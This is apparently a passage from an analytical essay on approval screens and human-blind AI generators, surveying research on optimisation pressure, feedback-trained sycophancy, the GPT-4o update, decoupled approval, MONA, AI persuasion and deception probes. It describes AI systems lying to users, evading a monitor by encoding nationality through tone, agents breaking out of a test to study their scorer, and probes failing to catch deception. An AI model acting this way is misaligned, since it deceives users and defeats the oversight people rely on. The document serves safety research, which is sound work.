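Q(x) is the chance that the generator produces design x, and P(x) is the chance that a design reaching the reviewers is x. If the screen passes one design in a hundred, each design that passes is 100 times as common among those the reviewers see as among those the generator produces, a shift of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If the screen passes half the designs, the shift is one bit.

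For picking the best of n designs, imagine ranking everything the generator could produce by its score, and let v be the share that scores lower than a given design. A random design is equally likely to have any v between 0 and 1. The best of n has a rank below v only if all n designs do, which has probability vⁿ, so its probability density is nvⁿ⁻¹. The shift is then

$$D = \int_0^1 n v^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n v^{n-1}\right)dv = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

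The formula's result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper limit on the shift. The true shift is smaller if the generator often repeats itself, and zero if it always produces the same design. The limit is 1.84 nats (2.65 bits) for n = 16 and 5.91 nats (8.5 bits) for n = 1,000.

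| Use of the screen | Largest shift in what reviewers see | What the generator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Veto that passes half | 1 bit | Nothing |
| Veto that passes 1% | 6.6 bits | Nothing |
| Best of 16 | 2.65 bits | Nothing |
| Best of 1,000 | 8.5 bits | Nothing |
| Best of 16, ten times, with retraining after each | 38.6 bits | Up to the whole shift |

A strict veto can therefore shift the designs more than choosing from a small batch does, even though a veto sounds milder.

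### Why a few bits can matter

These numbers measure the amount of information, not the harm it can do, which can be large even when the numbers are small. One bit is enough to record whether the reviewers read appendices. In the earlier illustration of a reward with the wrong sign, training raised the share of explicit text from 0.1% to about 80%, a shift of only 7.3 bits. Picking the best of a thousand could do nearly as much damage without any training. If a faulty screen gave explicit text its highest scores, it would pick an explicit passage from 63% of batches, because that share would contain at least one.

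Batch size matters a great deal for rarer outputs, because picking the best of n makes any kind of design at most n times as common. If one design in a million hides a serious flaw behind a presentation that the screen scores above everything else, picking the best of 16 selects such a design about 16 times in a million. The odds are the same for the next day's batch, because the generator hasn't changed.

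If engineers retrain the generator to reproduce the winning designs, however, the next batch starts from 16 in a million, and its winners include about 256 in a million. After five rounds, about 65% of the winners have the hidden flaw. Ten rounds have the same effect as choosing the best of 16¹⁰, or about a trillion designs. (This assumes that retraining copies the winners perfectly, which real training doesn't.)

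The information from a veto or a ranking ends up in the list of chosen designs, where people can read it, whereas training stores it in the generator. A generator that keeps a record of its rejected designs could also accumulate information without retraining.

The generator can learn from the screen's verdicts without having a concept of "reviewer". It might learn only that designs score higher when the table of delays is in an appendix rather than on the first page. That is already a human model in the broad sense of the term. It would be harder to find than the explicit thinking about people that Garrabrant wanted to detect, because it looks like a rule about page layout.

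### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on yes-or-no verdicts. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the conversations that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down, then collected new conversations.

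In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users tell a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and reward it for encouraging them, which it learned to do. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the method could build only on random variation in the chatbot's own answers. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

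Most real users would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a user population in which only 2% did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from the background it had on each user, and it encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An example with invented numbers shows why. Good advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. Giving everyone good advice then gets an average approval of 78.8%, and encouraging everyone gets 11.6%. Encouraging only the vulnerable 2% gets 80.2%, so training favours it even though the gain is tiny.

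The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the chatbot's results on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, which could have given a developer false confidence. Second, they used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter did not flag.

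The veto results are relevant to the compromise because GPT-4o-mini was a separate screen with a human model. A screen that only blocks lies doesn't change the chatbot. If the screen also decides what goes into the training data, the chatbot learns from whatever it lets through, including anything it should have blocked.

These experiments don't show how quickly a human-blind generator would learn the same things. Llama was trained on an enormous amount of text about people before the first thumbs up, and the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The same would be true of the city's generator if it was never told which reviewer received which design. But the booking lie doesn't require much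 knowledge of people. The chatbot only had to learn that reporting success scores better than reporting an error, and a transit generator could learn to leave out a flaw in the same way.

A generator might learn to withhold information even when its aims match the reviewers' exactly. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that if a person makes more mistakes when given complete information, an assistant with the same aims can sometimes get a better result for that person by showing less. If tired reviewers choose worse designs when the files are long, training on the results of their choices would teach the generator to shorten the files, and it might cut the table of delays.

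### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months after Williams and colleagues published their simulations, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

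OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the experts' impressions and released the new version. Three days after the release began, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it started restoring the old version.

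OpenAI trained the model partly on users' ratings and then relied on users' reactions in a trial to decide whether to release it. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well in the trial. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

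This is weaker evidence about cause than the simulations provide, because the update combined several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. But it shows that a large company can release a model with this fault even when its own experts have noticed something wrong.

### Decoupled approval

Researchers have looked for ways to train a system on approval without rewarding it for influencing that approval. Much of this work uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from a system's actions, through the parts of the world they affect, to its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains that a system can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from an action to the reward. A designer who cuts the path removes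 the incentive, however capable the system is.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to stop an action from influencing its own approval score. In ordinary training, the system is scored on the action it just took, so an action that interferes with the scoring can raise its own score. In decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one and asks its supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer.

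For example, a robot might either collect an apple, which its supervisor scores at 1, or move the blocks that record its score. The supervisor scores moving the blocks at 0, but moving them adds 10 to the recorded score. In ordinary training, collecting the apple therefore gets 1 and moving the blocks gets 10. Under decoupled approval, if the robot takes each action half the time, the interference adds an average of 5 to the recorded score for either action, because it happens equally often whichever action the robot asks about. Collecting the apple then averages 6 and moving the blocks averages 5, so the difference is still 1, as in the supervisor's own scores.

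Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where a system collected apples and the distance between two movable blocks recorded its feedback. An ordinary system interfered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected very few apples. Training on approval for each action, without decoupling, reduced the interference rate to 18%. Adding decoupling reduced it to 6%, the same rate as for a system whose feedback was out of reach, and the decoupled system collected nearly as many apples as that system.

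Another experiment used a trained detector to penalise interference. The detector caught every case in a system that had never trained against it. But a system that trained against it ended up interfering in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so undetected. It had learned to move each block a little at a time. An approval screen used in training could fail in the same way.

Decoupled approval needs a supervisor who can accurately judge actions that the system never carries out. In the experiments, the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, and the systems took roughly 100 million steps to train. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that interference affects the scores of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for actions that raise only their own scores.

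A persuasive transit proposal improves the reviewers' opinion of itself without changing their opinion of the other designs. Decoupled approval could therefore remove the reward for altering the computer that stores the reviewers' scores, but a generator would still be rewarded for exploiting the reviewers' blind spots.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) deals with parts of the world that a system may affect but should not use as a means to its reward. It calls such a part "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. People's political beliefs might be an example. The paper's method treats decoupled approval as a special case.

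The designer first decides what is delicate, then forecasts how it would develop if the system took some harmless default action. Training scores each real action as if the delicate part had followed that forecast:

$$\text{score}(a) = U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

Here a is the action, ā is the default action, and Z_ā is the state of the delicate part after the default. In the transit case, the delicate part could be residents' opinions. Given the opinions residents have now, Plan A would earn 60% approval and Plan B would earn 50%, but Plan B includes a publicity campaign that would raise its approval to 80%. Ordinary training favours B, 80 to 60. A path-specific objective holds opinions at their forecast level, so the campaign doesn't raise B's score and the objective favours A, 60 to 50.

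In a small test, a simulated agent could reach an ice cream before it melted only by pushing someone off the path into a river. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushed the person. An agent with a path-specific objective took the longer route and got a tenth of the reward. It would still take the short path if the person was already in the river for some other reason.

Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles. The unmodified system made users' tastes more predictable. The path-specific versions slowed this drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. They didn't stop it, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part tends to stay in good condition without deliberate manipulation,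 which they say is hard to prove.

It also requires a good causal model. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish how much of an action's effect passes through people's opinions, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. A forecast of opinions is itself a human model, although designers can keep it out of the system they are training. The simplest version avoids a forecast by holding opinions fixed at what they are today.

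Farquhar and colleagues show that one earlier proposal amounts to this simplest version. In that proposal, designers learn a model of a person's preferences, freeze it, and use it to reward the system. For the city, this would mean using a fixed copy of the approval screen to train the generator. The generator would gain nothing by changing what residents think, since the copy wouldn't change with them. It could still gain by finding designs that the copy scores too highly, and those errors would remain because the copy is fixed.

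### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step for the high scores it makes possible later. This lets a system learn long plans, including plans to make its own evaluation easier. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which removes the link between early steps and later scores. The method rewards each step only for its own result, plus an overseer's score for how useful the step looks for the future. It fits the view of Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, that people should oversee how systems work.

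$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + r_i^{A}$$

Here r_i is the reward for step i, γ sets how much weight later rewards get, and r_i^A is the overseer's score for future usefulness.

Suppose a generator first writes the traffic scenarios for testing its design and then designs the network. The overseer scores thorough scenarios 0.8 and easy ones 0.6, but the finished design scores 0.7 on the thorough scenarios and 1.0 on the easy ones. Ordinary training that weights both steps equally adds the two scores and so favors easy scenarios, 1.6 to 1.5. MONA uses only the overseer's score to train the first step, so the generator learns to write thorough scenarios.

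In a similar experiment from the paper, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, and its bad code scored well on them. The version trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code, according to separate, higher-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary system learned to convey nationality through tone, which the monitor almost never detected.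 It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English teacher with identical figures. The MONA system's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and its score was about as high as possible without that information.

When the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion of a summary with the results that a fixed copy of the decision-maker got from it, the system learned to signal nationality to the copy. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without looking at how it turned out. This prevents the system from learning a brilliant strategy that no overseer would recognise in advance. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players and later proved excellent. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems far more capable than people. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think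 better monitoring is enough.

MONA offers the city little protection if the generator produces a complete design in one step, because a flattering design that gets a high score is then a single-step problem. The MONA paper says the method can't fix such problems and gives sycophancy as an example. A generator that works in many steps would benefit more, but it would also learn more about its overseers, because a 20-step design would receive 20 scores instead of one. Decoupled approval and path-specific objectives don't reduce the information in the scores either. All three methods change what a system gains from influencing people, so they suit systems that developers were going to train on approval anyway, but they won't keep a generator human-blind.

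### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers who train on scores can still limit which parts of a system's output the scores depend on. OpenAI trains its models partly with graders, which are language models that read a record of the work and score it. It aims to keep the graders from scoring the chain of thought, which it monitors for signs of misconduct.

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning during some of its recent training. After studying the effects, OpenAI was less concerned about these incidents, but it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning harder to monitor. It kept its policy and is working to prevent further accidents.

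The loan experiment suggests that this precaution won't prevent all concealment, because a system can come to hide information even when nothing in its training penalises openness. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so training rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and kept signalling it through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before they trained it.

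Withholding scores from a system also works only if the system can't get them another way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their scorer worked.

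## How close predicting approval is to manipulating people

Training a chatbot on its users' ratings gives it an incentive to manipulate those users. An approval screen lacks that incentive because it gets no reward from the verdicts it predicts. Kumar and Garrabrant's warning still applies to it, because they thought that modelling people is very close to manipulating them.

Predicting approval may be close to manipulating people in three senses. First, both may need the same knowledge. If that is the danger, developers have to leave the knowledge out of the system. Second, turning a predictor into a manipulator may take little extra machinery. If that is the danger, developers can keep the knowledge and prevent that change. Third, overseers who look inside a system may be unable to tell whether it is predicting or manipulating, in which case they will struggle to check that either precaution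 has worked. Garrabrant stressed this third sense in the conversation that Bensinger edited.

### From a predictor to a persuader

Let A(x, m) be the predicted chance that reviewers approve design x after reading message m about it. A screen receives a design with its message and returns A(x, m). A persuader uses the same function but holds the design fixed and searches for the best message:

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} A(x, m)$$

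M is the set of messages that somebody could write. If the contractor has a language model write 12 presentations of the bad design, the predictor can score each one without modification, and a few lines of code can pick the presentation with the highest score. In a conversation, the contractor can repeat this after every reply.

How much the loop achieves depends on the messages as well as the predictor. If the real effects of the candidate messages follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the predictor's scores have a correlation of ρ with those effects, then choosing the best-scoring of n messages gains on average

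$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,e_n$$

Here eₙ is how far the highest of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.63 for 12 draws and 1.87 for 20. With σ at 2 percentage points and ρ at 0.5, the best of 12 messages gains 1.6 points. If the language model's messages are nearly identical, so that σ is only 0.5, the gain drops to 0.4 points.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built this loop and tested it on people. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK took part, and 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o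 on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the other person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies (20 in the last experiment), and the predictor chose which one to send.

With open-source models, the predictor added 2.32 points to the average shift in opinion. It raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, so it matched or beat a much larger version of GPT-4o. Training the models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The predictor helped the commercial models less. It made no improvement in one experiment and added 0.80 points in the next, and the weighted average was 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the predictor has less to choose between,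 as would happen with a small σ.

This is direct evidence that turning a predictor into a persuader takes little work. But the researchers had trained their predictor to forecast changes of opinion, which makes it well suited to persuasion. A predictor of whether residents would like living with a finished transit system would be less useful for choosing what to say to them. The gain is also modest, and the messages, though persuasive, weren't necessarily manipulative. Manipulation means influencing people in ways they would reject if they understood them, so giving someone relevant facts isn't manipulation.

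Many of the "facts" were wrong, however. Fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and choosing replies with the predictor lowered that share by 2.22 percentage points among the open-source models. Other ways of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy more. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling one large Llama model to use fabricated information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so false claims look like a by-product of making many claims quickly. People would presumably object to being misled in this way, so a search for persuasive messages can lead to manipulation even if nobody intends to deceive them and no part of the software is built or trained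 to do so.

### How much knowledge of people persuasion takes

The same study found that detailed knowledge of individuals made models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In later experiments they also supplied nine personal details, such as age, education, party and trust in AI, either to the persuading model during its training or to the predictor. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point. By comparison, telling a model to provide information raised its effect from 8.34 points to 10.60.

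A predictor of how people in general react made models more persuasive, which supports Kumar and Garrabrant. Adding information about the particular listener helped little, which counts against the idea that every extra detail in a human model makes it much more dangerous. For the city, this means that removing the reviewers' personal details from the screen offers little protection from persuasion. The personal details in the study were fairly crude, though, and included nothing like which appendices a reviewer skips. The chatbots that learned from simulated users' feedback also singled out the few who rewarded harmful advice, so information about individuals can matter a lot when people differ sharply in what works on them.

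A later series of experiments suggests that volume is the main source of AI's advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The strongest humans were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they remained 4.1 points behind.

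The researchers then limited the AI to messages similar in length and speed to the debaters'. Normally it sent nearly 300 words almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under this limit, the AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, and the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that the other side had lied or made things up.

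In another experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers found no lasting effect on donations. This fading would do little to protect the city, because its reviewers approve a design once, on the afternoon they read about it.

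A persuader that wins by saying a lot doesn't need deep insight into the person it is talking to. Moore, Cooper and colleagues used a game called MindGames to test more directly whether a player can work out what somebody knows and wants and then use it. Psychologists call the general ability to explain and predict behaviour from mental states "theory of mind". In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target is a simple program that picks whichever proposal best fits its assigned values and the facts it has. It is missing four facts, and the persuader wins by revealing the right two. Revealing all four loses, because together they make a different proposal look best. In one version the persuader can see the target's knowledge and values, and in the other it has to ask.

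*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games when it could see the target's mental states, compared with 22% for human players. When players had to find out the mental states themselves, humans won 29% and o1-preview did no better than chance. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer model, o3, which won 65% of games when the mental states were visible and 6% when they were hidden.

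Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people, who played the target with assigned values. o3 now won 51% of games even when it couldn't see those values, compared with 34% for human persuaders, though that difference could be chance. It averaged only 0.4 questions a game but disclosed more than four facts. Given the same conversations, the program would have agreed in only 2% of games. People's choices almost never served their assigned values worse than the program's would have, so they weren't simply making mistakes. The researchers think that people volunteered information and may have gone along with the persuader when two options looked equally good to them.

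These experiments weaken the argument that manipulation needs a good human model, but they don't show whether a human-blind generator would be harmful, because every model tested was trained on an enormous amount of human text. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at asking the right questions.

The jump from 6% to 65% is the more worrying result for an approval screen. The model was poor at finding out what the target knew and valued but very good at using that information, which a predictor could supply. In a final experiment, where people kept their own opinions, seeing the target's views raised o3's success from 43% to 94%. That comparison is based on 18 games with visible views and 23 without, and it loses statistical significance when the researchers relax their rules for excluding games. It also seems to conflict with the tiny effect of personalisation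 in the study of 76,977 people. A likely explanation is that the information given to the persuader in MindGames shows which missing facts would change the target's decision, while a person's age and party don't. If so, the sensitive part of a screen is whatever it reveals about what would change a verdict.

### Whether overseers can see the difference

Garrabrant's sense of closeness is about inspection. Researchers have studied parts of the problem with probes, small classifiers that try to read a property from a network's internal activity. The results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed, even on whether a probe has found a model of the user. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on a Llama model to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a conversation, with 94% to 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these probes with a classifier that has no access to the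 network and only counts words and letter sequences in what the user wrote. That classifier scored 91% to 98%, so the probes may have picked up the wording of the conversation. The comparison leaves open whether the model also represents its user.

Changing the internal activity gives better evidence than reading it. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that can decode what a language model has inferred about its user and replace it with a different inference. When the researchers changed the user's inferred intent but not the request, they changed whether the model refused. So at least some models have a representation of the user that affects what they do, and overseers can locate it.

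Finding a user model doesn't show what the system uses it for. The most encouraging work on that question compares sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) represents each as a direction in the network's activity and measures their similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine falls from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25, so the network has separated the two by then. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that pushing a model's activity away from sycophancy reduced sycophantic agreement to 33%, while the model still agreed with 78% of correct statements about difficult facts. A harder push reduced these figures to 9% and 72%.

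Both results show that pleasing people and informing them can be told apart inside a network. But the researchers already had the right answers, so they could label each case of agreement. The city has no such labels for transit designs, which is why it needs reviewers.

Lie detection has a similar record. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes on falsehoods that nobody could spot from the text alone. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times, kept the question only if the answer never changed, and then added a hint that pushed the model towards another answer. The paper reports that probes can catch this kind of deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) gives less favourable results. Its probe for falsified work scored about 98% on the usual summary measure, which is the chance of ranking a falsified case above an honest one. But with a threshold that raised false alarms on 2%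 of neutral turns, the probe caught 57% of the falsified cases, and with a threshold that raised them on 1%, it caught only 19%.

Probes also react to the wrong things. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes, many of which miss falsehoods when the model plays a character such as a conspiracy theorist. Each probe fails at least one test of whether it confuses truth with something correlated with it, such as following instructions. Some probes also raise false alarms. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, shows that a set of deception probes often flag sarcasm or a model's translation of somebody else's lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a general probe flags a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, while a narrower probe for outright lies classifies it correctly.

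Even a perfect lie detector would miss much manipulation, because a generator can mislead reviewers while saying only true things, for example by moving the table of delays to an appendix. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) studies omission separately from fabrication, and cites evidence that a model can represent different types of deception differently. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) comes closest to a manipulation probe. It trains probes to detect whether a persuasion attempt succeeds, the personality of the person being persuaded, and whether the argument appeals to logic, emotion or credibility. These probes couldn't distinguish an honest engineer from the contractor if both successfully appealed to logic.

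There may also be no internal sign of deceptive intent for a probe to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models with equally hostile behavior, a "liar" and a "fanatic". A probe based on questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" detects the liar but largely misses the fanatic, whose internal activity is close to that of an honest model. A generator that had learned from verdicts to put bad news in appendices could similarly have no intention to deceive.

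Overseers can also run experiments on a model's behaviour. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, finds that models can produce deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism that researchers had proposed for it. But in some of his tests, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model preferred to deceive. The city could run a similar test by telling a generator, in half of its trials, that reviewers will read every appendix. If the table of delays moved to the front in those trials, the generator would be adapting its honesty to its audience. A generator whose reports didn't change would pass, but it might still routinely hide bad news.

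### What a bare verdict gives away

The claim that a predictor needs little change to become a persuader has the best support, because Hackenburg and colleagues made that change and measured the result. The claim about shared knowledge holds for general patterns in how people react, but much less for personal details. Garrabrant's complete pessimism looks too strong, since probes can separate pleasing from informing in labelled cases, but they fail too often for a city to rely on them for its safety.

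A screen that returns only "pass" or "fail" writes no messages, so by itself it can do very little to persuade anyone. But somebody else could use its verdicts to search for a persuasive presentation, and hiding the scores may not prevent this. Suppose the appeal of different presentations of one bad design follows a bell curve, and the screen passes the most appealing twelfth. A contractor who keeps trying until one passes needs 12 attempts on average, and the presentation that passes is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. If he instead saw the scores of 12 presentations and picked the best, it would average 1.6, slightly less than he gets from the verdicts alone.

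A lenient screen helps him less. If half of all presentations pass, those that do average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and he can't tell which of them is best by making more attempts. He can get around this by attaching each presentation to a series of worse and worse designs and finding the point at which the screen begins to reject them, which gives him something close to the hidden score. Each query can halve the range in which that point lies, so ten queries locate it to about one part in a thousand.

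Putting each design into the standard format first prevents this, because the screen then computes A(x) instead of A(x, m) and has no information about which presentation works best.

The format protects only the screen. If the reviewers then receive the generator's full proposal, the generator can overwhelm them with claims, as the AI systems did to the debaters' audiences, even if it has never had access to a predictor. The only measure that closed the gap in those experiments was limiting how much and how fast the AI could write, and the city could put a similar limit on whatever reaches its reviewers.

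## Whether a capable system can be kept ignorant of people

Isolating the approval screen achieves little if the generator can learn what reviewers like from another source. In 2021 Paul Christiano considered making AI systems safer by hiding information about people from them, but decided against relying on this. Later research has kept language models ignorant of some narrow subjects, but information about people is much harder to remove from training data than a branch of biology.

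### Honest answers and predicted answers

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano imagines training one AI system both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. Its developers pick questions that people can answer reliably and train the system to match those answers. They hope it will answer harder questions honestly, by translating what it has learned about the world into plain language. Christiano calls this the intended policy. But the system could also match the answers by predicting what a person would say, which he calls the instrumental policy. Nobody can tell the two policies apart during training, because people answer the chosen questions correctly and so both policies give the same answers.

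When people are wrong, honest answers differ from the answers people would give. In an example from *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, a system watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. Suppose the system can work out from the video that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow and keep it secret. An honest system reports the blackmail when asked. A system that predicts human answers replies that nothing is wrong, because a deceived person would give that answer.

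Christiano gives two reasons why training might produce the predictor. First, the training answers may contain mistakes, and a system that reproduces them by predicting people will score higher than one that answers honestly. Second, prediction may be simpler to learn. A system that already models people can reuse its model of how they use language, while an honest system needs its own rules for translating between its model of the world and human language.

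His illustrative figures are a trillion bits for the model of the world (N), 10,000 bits for honest translation and 1,000 bits for predicting human answers. If training favours simpler systems, so that each extra bit halves a system's chance, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{predictor})} = \frac{2^{-(N+10{,}000)}}{2^{-(N+1{,}000)}} = 2^{-9{,}000}$$

Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the direction of the bias is plausible.

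Hiding information about people from the system would reverse the bias towards predicting human answers. Suppose a usable model of people takes 50,000 bits (an invented figure) and the system has none of it. Predicting human answers then takes 51,000 bits and answering honestly takes 10,000, so training favours honesty. This is another argument for the human-blind systems that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

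### Why Christiano rejects hiding information

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano accepts that total ignorance would prevent a system from reusing a human model in this way, but he doubts that developers can achieve it. Anything people make reveals something about how they think and which concepts come naturally to them. In the invented example, prediction becomes simpler than honesty again once such clues have supplied more than 41,000 of the 50,000 bits. Christiano thinks moderate leakage might be harmless, but it would make him "quite uncomfortable". The system might also learn an intermediate policy that uses the leaked information.

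A system could also give misleading answers without starting from a human model. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes how an idealised person answers a question:

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\ P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

Here q is the question, ω is what the person observes, s is a possible course of events, and O(s) is what the person would observe if s happened. The person works out which events would fit the observations, then answers on that basis. An AI system could learn to do the same by translating its own knowledge into what a person would observe and answering from that. In the transit example, the system's simulation shows the central interchange jamming, but the main file contains only a smooth timetable. A system that answers from the file will report that the trains run on time.

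Christiano argues that hiding information can't prevent this, because the training answers already reveal enough about how people picture the world. This objection applies less to the compromise's generator, which produces designs and never trains on human answers. It would apply fully if the city also trained the generator to explain its designs to reviewers.

He objects more generally that the system's safety would depend on a secret. The facts about people stay the same, so the protection weakens as AI systems get better at working them out. He sometimes hopes for protection from a training process that is too complex for the system to reason about because other AI systems take part in it. Developers could make that process more complex as the system became more capable. He compares this to keeping a cryptographic key secret, whereas hiding facts about people is more like hiding how the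 code works.

Christiano therefore preferred methods that would work even if the system had a good model of people. In one attempt, the system learns to produce both an honest answer and a predicted human answer, and training requires the two to agree on questions that people answer correctly. Specifying both takes 11,000 bits. But only about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people would use language correctly enough for the answers to agree, so requiring agreement reduces the bits needed to specify the model of people by about 10,000. That leaves 1,000 extra bits, the same as for prediction alone. A slower, more careful labelling process then supplies cases in which ordinary human answers are wrong, so that predicting those answers no longer fits the data.

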